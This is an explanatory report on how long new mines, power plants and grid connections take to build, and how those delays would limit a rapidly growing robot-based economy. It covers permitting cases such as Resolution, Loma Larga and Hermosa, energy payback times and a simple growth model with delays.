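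The company also needs permits to use land and water and to store waste. Once it has those and the money, it can dig the pit or shafts and build a processing plant, roads, power lines and a dump for tailings, the ground-up rock left after processing. Output then rises gradually to full capacity, a stage called the ramp-up. Some lithium mines have an extra wait because the sun takes more than a year to concentrate the salty water they pump into ponds, according to the IEA's *Reliable supply of minerals*.

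The table shows average times for 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023, taken from the S&P Global study *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024). Most of the permitting falls in the second column.

| Metal (number of mines) | Discovery, exploration and studies | Wait before construction | Construction to startup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (70) | 11.9 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years | 15.2 years |
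| Copper (34) | 12.4 years | 1.4 years | 2.4 years | 16.2 years |
| Zinc (9) | 11.4 years | 2.1 years | 2.2 years | 15.8 years |
| Nickel (13) | 11.0 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 17.5 years |
| All mines (127) | 11.9 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years | 15.7 years |

Lead times vary far more between individual mines than between metals. The quickest of the 127 mines took six years and the slowest took 32, according to S&P Global. The IEA found a similar average for mines that opened in the 2010s but gave 4–5 years for construction, probably because it included some of the wait before building began. The IEA's average comes from only 35 projects, according to the Mining Association of Canada's *2023 Report* (2023).

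### Why published lead times disagree

S&P Global's latest figures come from a July 2026 study of 232 mines and projects, all on deposits found since 1990, by Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*. The 203 mines already operating took 14 years on average. The other 29 have had feasibility studies but aren't producing yet, and they will have taken nearly 30 years if they open when expected. S&P Global estimated the opening date itself where the owner gave none. Together they average 16 years:

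(203 × 14 + 29 × 30) / 232 = 16

The result therefore depends on how many unopened mines one includes. For copper alone, S&P Global gives 17.5 years.

Whether unopened mines are counted also explains most of the disagreement about the United States. Only three US mines in the 2002–2023 data had opened, and they took 13 years on average. Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2024) added ten US projects that hadn't opened, which raised the average to 29 years and implies about 34 years for those ten. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) gave 19.1 years for the United States, and it included only 20 unopened mines worldwide, compared with 141 in the 2024 study.

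The 29-year figure is a poor estimate of how long it takes to open a mine in the United States. Bonakdarpour and colleagues assumed a 2030 opening for projects whose owners had announced no date. One such project is Pebble, an Alaskan copper deposit found in 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency has prohibited its construction, and a federal court upheld the prohibition on 1 December 2026, according to the NRDC's *Court Upholds Win Against the Pebble Mine* (2026). Counting Pebble as a 40-year project makes little sense when it may never open. The US mining industry's trade association, which wants faster permits, supported the study but supplied no data.

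Country averages can also be based on very few mines. Zambia has the longest average in the 2024 study, at 34 years, yet new projects there are helping to narrow the projected copper gap. Laos has the shortest, at roughly 10 years, according to the International Copper Association Australia's *The Long Road To Copper* (2024).

### Are lead times getting longer?

Manalo reported in 2025 that mines that opened in 2020–2024 took an average of 17.8 years from discovery to opening, nearly three times as long as those that opened in the 1990s. Much of that increase may come from the choice of sample. If a study includes only deposits found since 1990, as the 2026 update does, any mine that opened by 1999 must have taken less than ten years. Such a sample leaves out slower mines that opened in the 1990s, because geologists found those deposits before 1990.

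A comparison of later periods is less affected by this problem. According to S&P Global, mines that opened in 2005–2009 took 12.7 years, and those that opened in 2020–2023 took 17.9. Its sample at the time went back to discoveries from 1980, so a mine opening in 2005 could have taken up to 25 years and still been included. So lead times have probably risen by several years, but not threefold.

New mines take so long partly because companies have already found many of the deposits near the surface, and deeper deposits need more drilling before engineers can plan a mine. The average copper drill hole is now about 600 metres deep, nearly 50% deeper than in 2010.

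### Years when nobody was trying to build

Time since discovery includes years when a mine wasn't worth building. Companies found many of the nickel deposits that took longest to develop between the mid-1980s and mid-1990s, when nickel was cheap and loans were hard to get. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years, including 12 after the feasibility studies, while the project changed hands and its owners looked for money. A lithium deposit in Nevada that geologists found in 1978 still wasn't producing 46 years later, but for much of that time few people wanted lithium batteries.

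Governments can also stop the work. Manalo notes that a Philippine province's 12-year ban on open-pit mining delayed the Tampakan copper project. He also notes that three Russian deposits found around the time the Soviet Union collapsed took unusually long to develop.

Explorers have already discovered many deposits that a robot boom could use. Of the 165 major copper deposits that aren't yet producing, 17 have reached construction or the final preparations for production, according to S&P Global. Another 135 haven't completed feasibility studies, which leaves 13 that have finished their studies but not started building. If demand for copper jumped, the 17 could start producing within a few years, and the 13 perhaps a year or two after them if they had permits. Most of the 135 would need more drilling and engineering first.

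These numbers also give some reason to doubt that permits cause most of the delay. Manalo blames permits for most of the postponements at mines due to open in 2026 or later. That may be right for projects near the end of the process, but more than four-fifths of the undeveloped copper deposits haven't reached that stage.

### Resolution: 12 years for a land swap

The Resolution deposit in Arizona could become the largest copper mine in the United States. Geologists found it in 1995, more than a kilometre underground. Part of the land above it is Oak Flat, a national forest campground that Apache tribes consider sacred.

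In 2014 Congress ordered the Forest Service to swap the land for other property owned by Resolution Copper, a joint venture of the miners Rio Tinto and BHP. The swap took 12 years. Federal agencies withdrew and paused approvals, and opponents won a court order temporarily blocking the swap. On 13 March 2026 an appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to keep blocking it, and three days later the Forest Service completed the swap and issued its final decision, according to a press release from its parent department, USDA (2026).

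The same court declined to reconsider in September, with five judges dissenting. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeals Court Declines to Reconsider Oak Flat Land Transfer* (2026) reports that the underlying lawsuit continues. The Center, one of the groups suing, objects that the planned mining method would collapse the ground into a massive crater and deplete groundwater.

Even if Resolution wins, it still needs state permits for water, air and tailings, and its owners haven't made a final decision to invest. They plan to spend about $500 million over two years on preparatory work, according to Rio Tinto's *Resolution Copper completes historic land exchange*. Rio Tinto's copper chief has suggested production might start in the mid-2030s, about 40 years after the discovery. Robots might sink the shafts faster, but they couldn't have shortened the dispute over who should own the land.

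### Loma Larga: a licence that lasted four months

Loma Larga is a gold deposit in southern Ecuador, next to highland wetlands that supply water to the city of Cuenca. In 2019, nearly 87% of voters in the nearby canton of Girón rejected mining in the area's water system, according to the Latin America Bureau. In 2021, 80% of voters in Cuenca supported protecting the city's water sources from mining. A 2023 court ruling also held up the project, but Ecuador's president extended the company's concession and merged the environment ministry with the mining ministry, according to Environmental Health News' *Ecuador's Cajas highlands brace for gold rush*.

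The government issued an environmental licence in mid-2025. In September more than 100,000 people marched through Cuenca to demand that the government revoke it (Mongabay's *100,000 Ecuadorians protest Canadian mining project threatening key water source*, 2025). It did so in October, citing technical reports from the local drinking water and irrigation authorities (Engineering News' *Ecuador revokes environmental license for Canada's DPM to develop gold project*). S&P Global now sees no path to construction and has removed the project from its list.

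The mine's owner, DPM Metals, had planned to invest $419 million, so money wasn't the obstacle. At another deposit, Čoka Rakita in Serbia, the company plans to start construction in early 2027 and produce its first concentrate in the first half of 2029, according to Finance News Network's *DPM Metals Inc. Reports Record Financial Results for 2025*. Once it can start building, it expects to need only a little over two years.

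### Have permitting reforms worked?

US mine permits typically take seven to ten years, compared with about two in Canada and Australia, according to S&P Global. Much US ore lies under federal land, where a company must first get several agencies to accept its plan as complete, which often takes years. The government estimates that the environmental review that follows takes roughly four more years.

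But fast permitting doesn't guarantee a short lead time. Counting mines that haven't opened yet, lead times average 27 years in Canada, 29 in the United States and 20 in Australia. Bonakdarpour and colleagues note that environmental studies and talks with affected communities can take as long in Canada as in the United States. Canadian projects, however, reach production more reliably.

The main US reform is the wider use of FAST-41, a 2015 programme that publishes a timetable for each project's federal permits and coordinates the agencies involved. The first mining project to complete it was Hermosa, a zinc and manganese mine that the Australian company South32 is building in Arizona. The company's local president credits the programme with federal approval in just over two years, according to the Mining.com article *South32 breaks decade-long US permit curse at Arizona project*.

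That count seems to start some time after Hermosa joined the programme. The Permitting Dashboard's *South32 Hermosa Critical Minerals Project* (2023) lists it from 5 May 2023, and the Permitting Council's *First FAST-41 Covered Mining Project Completes Federal Permitting* (2026) announced the end of its federal permitting on 2 September 2026, three years and four months later. Hermosa also had an easier task than most mines on federal land, because Arizona had already permitted the mine itself and construction on private land was about half finished. The federal review covered a power line, a road, tailings storage and water discharge on public land.

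So FAST-41 may have saved several years at Hermosa, but one unusual project can't show how much it would save at a mine like Resolution. South32 says 57 mining projects have joined since, and these will provide more evidence. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill to open the programme to all mining projects, according to *Rep. Grijalva Responds to Forest Service Approval of Hermosa Mine Project*. Adelita Grijalva, who represents the area in Congress, opposes the expansion and says residents had too little chance to raise their concerns about groundwater and health.

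A mine approved quickly can still face a lawsuit. Environmental groups sued over Hermosa in September, arguing that regulators had approved the mine despite finding that it would harm endangered or threatened species (Myskow, 2026, *Environmentalists Sue Federal Agencies Over Nation's First Fast-Tracked Critical Minerals Mine*). In November, a judge refused to halt the mine's expansion while the case continues (Brean, 2026, *Judge denies bid to temporarily halt Hermosa mine expansion south of Tucson*). In August, another judge upheld the approval of Idaho's Stibnite mine (Northey, 2026, *Green groups lose court bid to halt Idaho mine*).

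The 2026 rulings on the Resolution, Hermosa, Stibnite and Pebble projects all left the federal agency's decision in place, whether or not it favoured the mine. A government that wants mines can therefore speed them up considerably, but developing a mine can take longer than one government stays in power.

Many other mining countries have changed their rules in the past three or four years, mostly to remove duplicate reviews and make the process clearer. Manalo warns against expecting too much of these reforms because local communities and Indigenous groups still have a decisive influence on approvals. The Loma Larga case supports this, since the government had already decided in the mine's favour.

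### Where output has grown quickly

Expanding an existing mine is usually faster than opening a new one. The company already has roads, power and a processing plant, it knows the rock, and regulators know the site. Copper companies now spend 43% of their exploration budgets around existing mines and 25% looking for entirely new deposits. S&P Global's average lead times exclude satellite mines that would use a neighbour's infrastructure, so they leave out some of the quickest additions.

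Miners can respond quickly to high prices, as they did with lithium. Prices surged between 2015 and 2017, companies invested heavily in Australia and elsewhere, and the new supply caused prices to collapse before the decade ended. The largest lithium mine, Greenbushes in Australia, and the largest brine operation, in Chile's Atacama desert, both planned to expand capacity by more than 2.5 times, according to the IEA. The collapse suddenly made mines much less profitable for the investors who had paid for them.

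Indonesia expanded nickel production by making foreign companies process the ore there. On 1 January 2020, two years earlier than planned, it banned exports of nickel ore. Chinese companies that urgently needed the ore invested or committed some $30 billion in Indonesian nickel, much of it in large industrial parks where many plants can share infrastructure. By 2021 the IEA expected Indonesia to provide around half of the world's growth in nickel output to 2025. But processing this ore into nickel for batteries releases more carbon dioxide than other methods and leaves large amounts of tailings, which are hard to dispose of safely. Some of the plants use hot, pressurised acid, a method with a history of delays and cost overruns.

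Smelters can also expand faster than mines because they don't have to wait for a new deposit. China's share of the world's copper smelting capacity rose from about 15% in 2005 to 50% in 2025, according to the IEA. Smelters now compete so hard for scarce ore that the standard fee for processing it fell to zero in 2026, and those outside China run at less than 70% of capacity. A robot industry that needed more copper would therefore run short of mining capacity well before smelting capacity.

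Fast permits alone save less time than these examples might suggest. Michigan permitted the Eagle nickel and copper mine just over a year after its feasibility studies, but the mine still took 12 years to go from discovery to production.

### What could AI, robots and money speed up?

The stages differ in what holds them up.

| Stage | What could shorten it | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
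| Discovery | AI analysis of geological data, more exploration money | Drilling to confirm that the ore is there |
| Drilling and studies | Many robot drills working at once, AI engineering | Measuring water and wildlife through the seasons |
| Permits and consent | New laws, more officials, agreements with residents | Lawsuits, votes and changes of government |
| Finance | High prices, guaranteed buyers, public money | Very little, if investors expect demand to last |
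| Construction | Robot crews working day and night | Sinking deep shafts, waiting for equipment |
| Ramp-up | Automated equipment, better control of the plant | Reaching the main ore, evaporating brine |

AI could help geologists find deposits by searching old surveys for patterns that people have missed. Saudi Arabia's state mining company, for example, has gained access to 90 years of underground data collected by the oil company Aramco. The IEA reports that venture capital is increasingly going into AI for mineral exploration and extraction, but this investment is weak evidence that the methods work, and it doesn't show how many years they might save.

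Finding deposits faster also wouldn't shorten the 16 years, because they are counted from discovery. Faster discovery would give companies more and perhaps better deposits to choose from, which matters most once a growing economy has used up the good ore. In the first few years of a robot boom, AI would be more useful for deciding where to drill next at known deposits and for designing the mines.

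A large robot industry could pay for much more exploration drilling. Companies budgeted $12.4 billion for exploration worldwide, about half of it for gold, according to S&P Global's *World Exploration Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The total fell for the third year in a row. It equals the price of about 410,000 robots at $30,000 each, so a large robot industry could easily double it.

Investors worry more about what the metal will sell for when the mine opens. Copper fell from $13,992 a tonne on 10 November 2026 to about $11,700 by the 26th, according to the International Copper Association Australia. Governments can reduce this risk by guaranteeing a minimum price or lending at low interest rates. Rich countries committed about $65 billion of public money to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, though the IEA says they have paid out far less.

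Robots could help most directly with construction. At Hermosa, labour shortages have added to costs, and installed steel costs about 2.5 times the original estimate. South32 approved the project in February 2024 and expects first production in early 2028, nearly four years later. The two shafts won't reach their final depth until about the end of 2026. Only a few machines fit at the bottom of a shaft, so digging speed wouldn't rise in proportion to the number of robots. But robots could build the surface plant at the same time and work around the clock.

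South32 is already automating some of the mining. Its underground machines will be autonomous, semi-autonomous or remotely controlled from a centre in the nearby town of Nogales. The automation is meant to make the mine easier to staff and run, and the company hasn't reported that it shortens construction.

Permits could become the main delay if robots and AI sped up the other steps. For a rough estimate, suppose they cut the remaining drilling and studies at a known copper deposit to three years and halved construction to 1.2 years, and that investors paid at once. If permits then took two years, the mine would open after 6.2 years, about as fast as the quickest of the 127 mines. If permits took 8.5 years, the middle of the US range, the mine would open after 12.7 years, two-thirds of it spent on permits. Companies could save some of that time by applying for permits while they drilled.

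Automation could make consent easier or harder to get. Cheap robot labour would lower the cost of storing waste safely and recycling water. South32 expects Hermosa to use about half a gallon of water per pound of metal, compared with 7–30 gallons at many older mines. But it has also promised to fill at least 80% of the mine's 800 to 900 jobs locally, in a county where unemployment is near 10%. A mine run entirely by robots would have few such jobs, so its owners would have to offer the people living beside it some other benefit.

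## Can power plants and grids keep up?

A hundred million robots drawing 1 kW each around the clock would use 876 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, about 3% of what the world generates. A billion would use 8,760 TWh, or 28%. Their computing would add to this, and building the factories and mines behind a growing fleet could take far more energy than the robots themselves use. In the United States, a new power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection. China adds about eleven times as much capacity each year as the United States does.

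### How much power does a robot use?

The 1 kW figure is Binder's assumption. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that renewables generated 10,730 TWh in 2025, or 33.8% of the world's electricity, so total generation was about 31,700 TWh.

| Humanoids in use | Average power | Electricity per year | Share of 2025 world generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 GW | 88 TWh | 0.3% |
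| 100 million | 100 GW | 876 TWh | 2.8% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 GW | 8,760 TWh | 28% |

World electricity demand grew by 849 TWh in 2025, so 100 million robots would use about as much electricity as one year's growth. They would also arrive over several years. In the plausible case based on Denain and Rivière's estimates, the fleet would reach 5–8 million at the end of 2030. If it then doubled every year, it would pass 100 million in 2034 or 2035.

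Measurements of a small humanoid suggest that 1 kW is on the high side. The 31 kg robot in *X2-N* (2026) drew 128–173 W from its battery when walking and 94–111 W when rolling on wheels built into its feet, though it wasn't doing heavy work. Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii explain in *Stay Seated* (2026) that robots with little gearing use power even when standing still, because their motors have to keep producing torque to hold up the body.

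Larger robots need more power. The American maker Figure says in *F.03 Battery Development* that its Figure 03 runs for five hours on a 2.3 kWh battery, an average of 460 W. *The Humanoid Robot Bottleneck Is the Battery* (2026), an article on a technology website, says Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 can do about two hours of active work on a battery of the same size, an average of about 1.15 kW, but cites no test. Power supplies for full-size humanoids often exceed 2 kW, according to *ToddlerBot* (2025), but a supply has to cover brief peaks, so its rating is a poor guide to average use.

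At 460 W each, a billion robots would use about 4,000 TWh a year, or 13% of world electricity generation. But none of these figures comes from a full-size humanoid lifting and carrying through a whole shift, so 1 kW is still a sensible, cautious assumption.

### Computing, factories and mines

Binder assumes that a server with eight AI chips draws about 12 kW. At Binder's central estimate of the computing a robot needs, one server could control 30 robots, so each robot would need another 0.4 kW for computing. For a billion robots, that comes to 3,500 TWh a year. The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, Evans and Nam (2026) report a higher figure of 788 TWh from the Energy Institute, a professional body. By either figure, this computing would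 take several times as much electricity as all data centres used in 2025.

The estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. If each robot needed 40 kW of computing, a hundred million would need 4,000 GW, more than all the world's power plants now produce on average. Robots would be unlikely to need that much for long, because the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. But newer uses such as AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text, so total use keeps rising.

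Making the robots' bodies takes little energy compared with running them. If every kilogram of an 80 kg robot took as much energy to make as a kilogram of aluminium, about 76 megajoules, the whole robot would take 1,700 kWh. It would use the same amount in ten weeks of work at 1 kW.

A new workplace takes far more energy to build. US manufacturing has roughly $415,000 of buildings and equipment per worker. The world uses about 600 billion billion joules of energy a year to produce a little over $100 trillion of goods and services, or very roughly 5 MJ per dollar. At that rate, building a workplace for one robot would take nearly 600 MWh, as much energy as the robot would use in 65 years. Building 100 million such workplaces in a year would take about a third of the world's present energy use, most of it as fuel.

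Many robots would start out in existing factories, where they would need little new equipment. Once the fleet outgrew those factories, each further doubling would require new factories, mines and power stations.

Replacing scarce copper with aluminium would add little to electricity demand. If power companies and builders replaced all 5.5 million tonnes of copper in the equipment that might accompany 100 million new robots, smelting the aluminium would take about 41 TWh, less than a twentieth of what the robots would use in a year.

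### Why new power takes years in the United States

The owner of a planned power plant must apply to connect it to the grid. The grid operator then studies whether its lines can carry the extra power and which upgrades the owner has to pay for. Plants and batteries with a combined capacity of 2,061 GW were waiting at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of a July 2026 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The typical project took well over three years to get a connection agreement and more than five years to start operating. Plants that opened between 2000 and 2007 took less than two years, according to an earlier summary by the association.

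The queue of projects waiting to connect to the grid is a poor guide to how much power is on the way. By the end of 2025, 13% of the capacity that developers had applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 was running, and 75% had been withdrawn. Over 40% of projects drop out even after signing a connection agreement. Many of the projects that drop out were speculative from the start, and each one makes the grid studies for the others harder.

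Reforms that federal regulators adopted in 2023 may be helping. Grid operators in California, Texas and much of the central United States signed record amounts of new agreements in 2025, and several now offer a fast track for urgently needed plants. Projects that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). That is still much longer than the roughly nine months it takes to build a Chinese robot factory.

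A grid connection may also depend on a new transmission line. A long line crosses many properties and often several states, so one refusal or lawsuit can hold up the whole route. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, lists new lines, grid connections, transformers and gas turbines among the bottlenecks for data centres, on a timeline that runs to six years.

Transformers raise the voltage of a power plant's electricity so that it can travel long distances without large losses. Clean Power Press' *gas turbine lead times 2026* reports waits of 24–36 months for the large transformers that power plants need. The site is not a strong source, but the IEA also reports that transformers are in tight supply.

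Gas turbines take even longer. Large ones now arrive more than five years after they are ordered, and a company that ordered one today could expect to run it from about 2031, according to Bobby Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute. Before 2022 the wait was 18–24 months. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) lists unfilled orders at the three largest makers: 116 GW at GE Vernova, 69 GW at Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines, or 220 GW in total. Running at full power, those turbines could supply about 157 million robots and their computing.

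Turbine makers are expanding, but orders have grown faster. Yearly demand has passed 100 GW, three times its level before the pandemic, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026) reports that data centre developers make up most of the demand at Siemens Energy.

Robots would have to compete with data centres for electricity. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, nearly twice as much as in 2025. The increase would be enough to run 53 million robots continuously at 1 kW each. Some of this computing might control robots, but most will serve other customers.

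Robot owners could afford to bid high. At Todd's estimate of three cents an hour, electricity for a robot costs about $260 a year, a tiny part of what its work would be worth. Siemens Energy says customers already pay extra for faster delivery (S&P Global). But a buyer who pays to move up the queue pushes someone else back, and total supply grows only when manufacturers open new production lines. Robot makers might gain more from a slump in AI spending. Developers plan 237 new US power plants, 222 of them gas-fired, and nobody knows how many they will finish (S&P Global). If data centre projects failed, their turbines and grid connections could go to factories.

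### How much faster is China?

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, including 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). In the United States, about 50 GW of projects from the connection queues began operating that year (Interconnection.fyi's *2024 to 2025 queue changes*).

Capacity overstates how much energy the new plants will produce, because solar panels rarely work at full power. If the solar panels average 15% of their rated output, the wind turbines 25%, and the other 109 GW, mostly coal and gas, 50%, China's additions in 2025 would supply about 130 GW on average. That is enough for 130 million robots at 1 kW each, or 94 million if we include the power for their computing. Other users in China will take most of this power, but if China keeps adding this much each year, it could probably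 supply its first hundred million robots over several years.

China's total generating capacity grew 16.1% to 3,890 GW in 2025, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). At that rate it would double in 4.6 years. World electricity demand grew 3%, a rate that would double it in 23 years. The IEA expects slightly faster growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, according to *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Even China's capacity is growing far more slowly than an economy that doubles every year.

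The United States has 52 GW of gas plants under construction, about twice as much as China, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). Over the next five years, though, a power shortage is much more likely to limit robot factories in the United States than in China.

### Building power plants on site

A factory or data centre can avoid the connection queue by generating its own electricity. US developers plan 189 GW of gas plants at data centres, about twice as much as at the end of 2025, according to a Global Energy Monitor count reported by Axios. Kauf's June presentation gives 47 GW. Such counts depend heavily on which proposals are considered realistic, and Jenny Martos, who wrote the Global Energy Monitor report, says that is now nearly impossible to tell.

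The IEA expects on-site gas to power only 15–27 GW of data centres by 2030. Satellite images show that land clearing or construction has started at about a fifth of the projects. A site off the grid needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in demand, so its owner has to install 30–70% more capacity than the site uses, which makes the turbine shortage worse.

Solar panels and batteries avoid both. Running 100 million robots on solar power alone would take about 670 GW of panels, assuming they average 15% of their rated output, plus some extra to cover storage losses. The world installed 647 GW in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Ember*. The robots would also need about 1.2 TWh of storage to work through the night, and more for cloudy weeks.

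That is nearly five times the 0.25 TWh of battery storage that Ember estimates was installed in 2025. But installations grew 46% that year, and at that pace they would reach 1.2 TWh a year around 2029 or 2030. Battery costs fell 20% in 2024 and another 45% in 2025. Chile and Australia have already installed enough storage to shift more than half of their new solar generation from midday to other hours.

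On-site solar power only works where there is enough space. In a sunny place, a good panel delivers about 40 W per square metre, averaged over day and night. A 100 MW factory would need 2.5 square kilometres of panels. There might easily be room for that at a remote mine, but not at a car plant in a city. Solar power works better for a whole fleet than for each site alone, because a grid can move power from sunny regions to cloudy ones.

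### How energy payback time caps growth

Building a power system takes energy, and its energy payback time is how long it takes to produce that much. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 MJ to make and produces 10 MJ a day. It pays back in ten days. If all the power from a field of such panels went into making more of them, the field would grow by a tenth of its size each day, compounded continuously, and double in 6.9 days. It couldn't grow faster, even if labour, land and machines cost nothing. In general,

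maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

Growth is slower if some of the power is used for other things. Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. If a fifth of their output went into making new panels, solar power could grow by at most 20% a year, compounded continuously, and would take at least three and a half years to double.

In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applied the same idea to every industry in the US input-output tables. An industry's payback time is how long it takes to produce as much of its own product as its expansion uses, including what its suppliers use. The table compares an economy running on today's mix of fuels with an all-electric, solar-powered one, both using present technology.

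| | Today's fuels | All-electric, with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time of electricity generation | 1 month | 19 months |
| Payback time of oil and gas extraction | 6 weeks | 4 days |
| Payback time of machine tool manufacturing | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Payback time of iron and steel | 2.6 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

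In today's economy, a power plant quickly generates as much electricity as was used to build it, partly because industry gets much of its energy by burning fuel directly. Once electricity has to replace all of that fuel, building a solar plant uses far more electricity.

The growth rates of 1.15 and 0.48 a year both assume leaner production methods than Binder's baseline, which gives 0.79 a year. Both also assume that the economy no longer provides for human workers, and neither includes construction delays. The fall from 1.15 to 0.48 therefore shows the effect of switching to solar power. Comparing 0.48 with 0.79 would understate that effect.

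This result casts doubt on Binder's earlier estimate that poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays would together reduce growth only from 0.79 to 0.59. Part 4 gives a rate below 0.59 even with leaner methods and no delays. In the earlier estimate, Binder accounted for the ores and the switch by doubling the capital that mining and drilling need. Storage would reduce the Part 4 rate further, since Binder found in Part 1 that adding batteries to solar power slows growth substantially. A reader of Part 1 objected that four hours of storage was far too little for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed.

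Real economies could keep their existing power plants running while they built solar panels, and falling solar costs would narrow the gap. But with today's technology, an economy that doubled every seven months would have to burn a great deal of fuel.

### How long could fossil fuels last?

Oil would run short first. By the end of 2024 the world had extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and roughly 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that now exist. Doubling that capital stock would take another 500 billion, plus 200–500 billion for transport and other uses during the build-out. That would leave a third to a half of the remaining oil, the most expensive part. Increasing the stock fivefold would take 2,500–3,500 billion barrels, far more than remain.

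| Fuel | Extracted so far | Still recoverable | Capital stock it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 1,570 billion barrels | 1,500 billion barrels | about 2 times today's |
| Gas | 150 trillion cubic metres | 790 trillion cubic metres | 8–10 times today's |
| Coal | 400 billion tonnes | roughly 10,000 billion tonnes | more than 10 times today's |

Oil is also the easiest of the three to replace. One of Binder's readers pointed out that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, and that power stations and smelters use relatively little oil. Electric trucks and mining machines would reduce oil use further. Binder agreed that the limit applies to today's production methods, so an oil shortage would force industry to change its engines and fuels before it stopped growth.

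The climate is the more serious limit. Binder estimates that a tenfold increase in capital would take about 675 trillion cubic metres of gas. Burning it would release about 1.3 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Each trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so the gas alone would add nearly 0.6°C.

Coal would be worse. Binder estimates that building the present capital stock took about 130 billion tonnes of coal. Nine more stocks of that size would take 1,170 billion tonnes, nearly three times all the coal mined so far. Burning that much would warm the planet by about another 1°C, not counting coal burned for other uses. If the economy doubled every year, most of the carbon dioxide would enter the air within a few years unless power plants captured it.

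### A solar system designed to multiply

Binder considers solar power the best way to keep growing fast. Wind and hydropower can't expand enough, and nuclear plants take too long to build. To find out how quickly solar power could multiply, Binder worked with Claude to design a system that uses as little material as possible and lasts one year instead of 25.

The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 g per square metre. Machines would roll it out over the ground and staple it down. The film contains two very thin layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well. One layer captures visible light and the other the infrared that passes through. A square metre takes about 4.1 MJ to make and delivers 40 W on average, so the film takes 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it.

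Cables, converters and storage take more energy to make than the film. Batteries would store power for the night by turning rust into iron and back again. With these batteries and a 1,000 km transmission line, the system takes 0.90 MJ to build for each watt it delivers. A watt is one joule per second, so the system delivers that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. The table also includes the factories that would make all this.

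| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the solar system | 7 days |
| Energy to build the factories and vehicles as well | 13 days |
| Delays in making materials and building factories as well | 16 days |
| Factories as capital-intensive as today's, without those delays | 32 days |

The last row is the most reassuring, because it doesn't depend on the lightweight factories that Claude designed. Even so, several parts of the solar system are unproven:

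- Double-layer perovskite cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but no one has deployed them at scale. Binder needs whole panels to reach 25% and survive a year outdoors behind very thin moisture barriers.
- The batteries rely on a cheap catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Replacing it with a simpler one would lower the share of stored energy that the battery returns from 55% to about 50%.
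- Robots would have to make, move and install everything with almost no waiting between steps.

At 100,000 GW, about 28 times the world's present electricity output, the perovskite layers would also need more caesium and more iodine than known reserves contain. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing cells without caesium. The same system would use only 9% of copper reserves.

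The design makes it plausible that solar power could one day double within a month or two, even if several parts turn out worse than Binder hopes. A company that needs electricity in 2028 will still have to use silicon panels, lithium batteries and whatever turbines it can get. Cheap energy also wouldn't remove the other limits on growth. When Binder made all energy free in the model with today's fuels, the maximum growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months, because the economy still had to make its steel and machine tools.

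## Do long lead times stop growth, slow it or only delay it?

If every new factory, power station and mine started working the moment someone ordered it, Binder's automated economy could double in about 11 months at emergency utilisation. In practice, these facilities take months or years to open. A delay in every round of building slows growth but never stops it. A shortage at the start of a boom can hold growth back for several years and then ease. Growth stops only if the economy needs something it can't replace and can't make more of.

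### What a delay does to steady growth

Suppose working capital K can produce new capital at a rate of rK a year, but each new machine or building starts work L years after companies pay for it. The capital that starts work today comes from the output of L years ago, so

dK/dt = r × K(t − L)

If capital grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller L years ago by a factor of e^(−gL). Growth therefore solves

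g = r × e^(−gL)

The table uses r = 0.79 a year, Binder's growth rate before delays. The last column, e^(gL) − 1, is the capital that companies have paid for but can't use yet, per dollar of capital in use.

| Delay (L) | Growth rate per year (g) | Doubling time | Capital still waiting, per dollar at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years | none |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years | $0.34 |
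| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years | $1.10 |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years | $2.30 |
| 16 years | 0.12 | 5.8 years | $5.70 |

The equation has a positive solution for any finite delay, but a long delay makes other improvements much less useful. If the economy learned to produce capital twice as fast, the growth rate would double with no delay, rise from 0.59 to 0.97 with a half-year delay, and rise only from 0.12 to 0.15 with a 16-year delay. Binder revisited the treatment of delays in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* because delays matter more when growth is faster.

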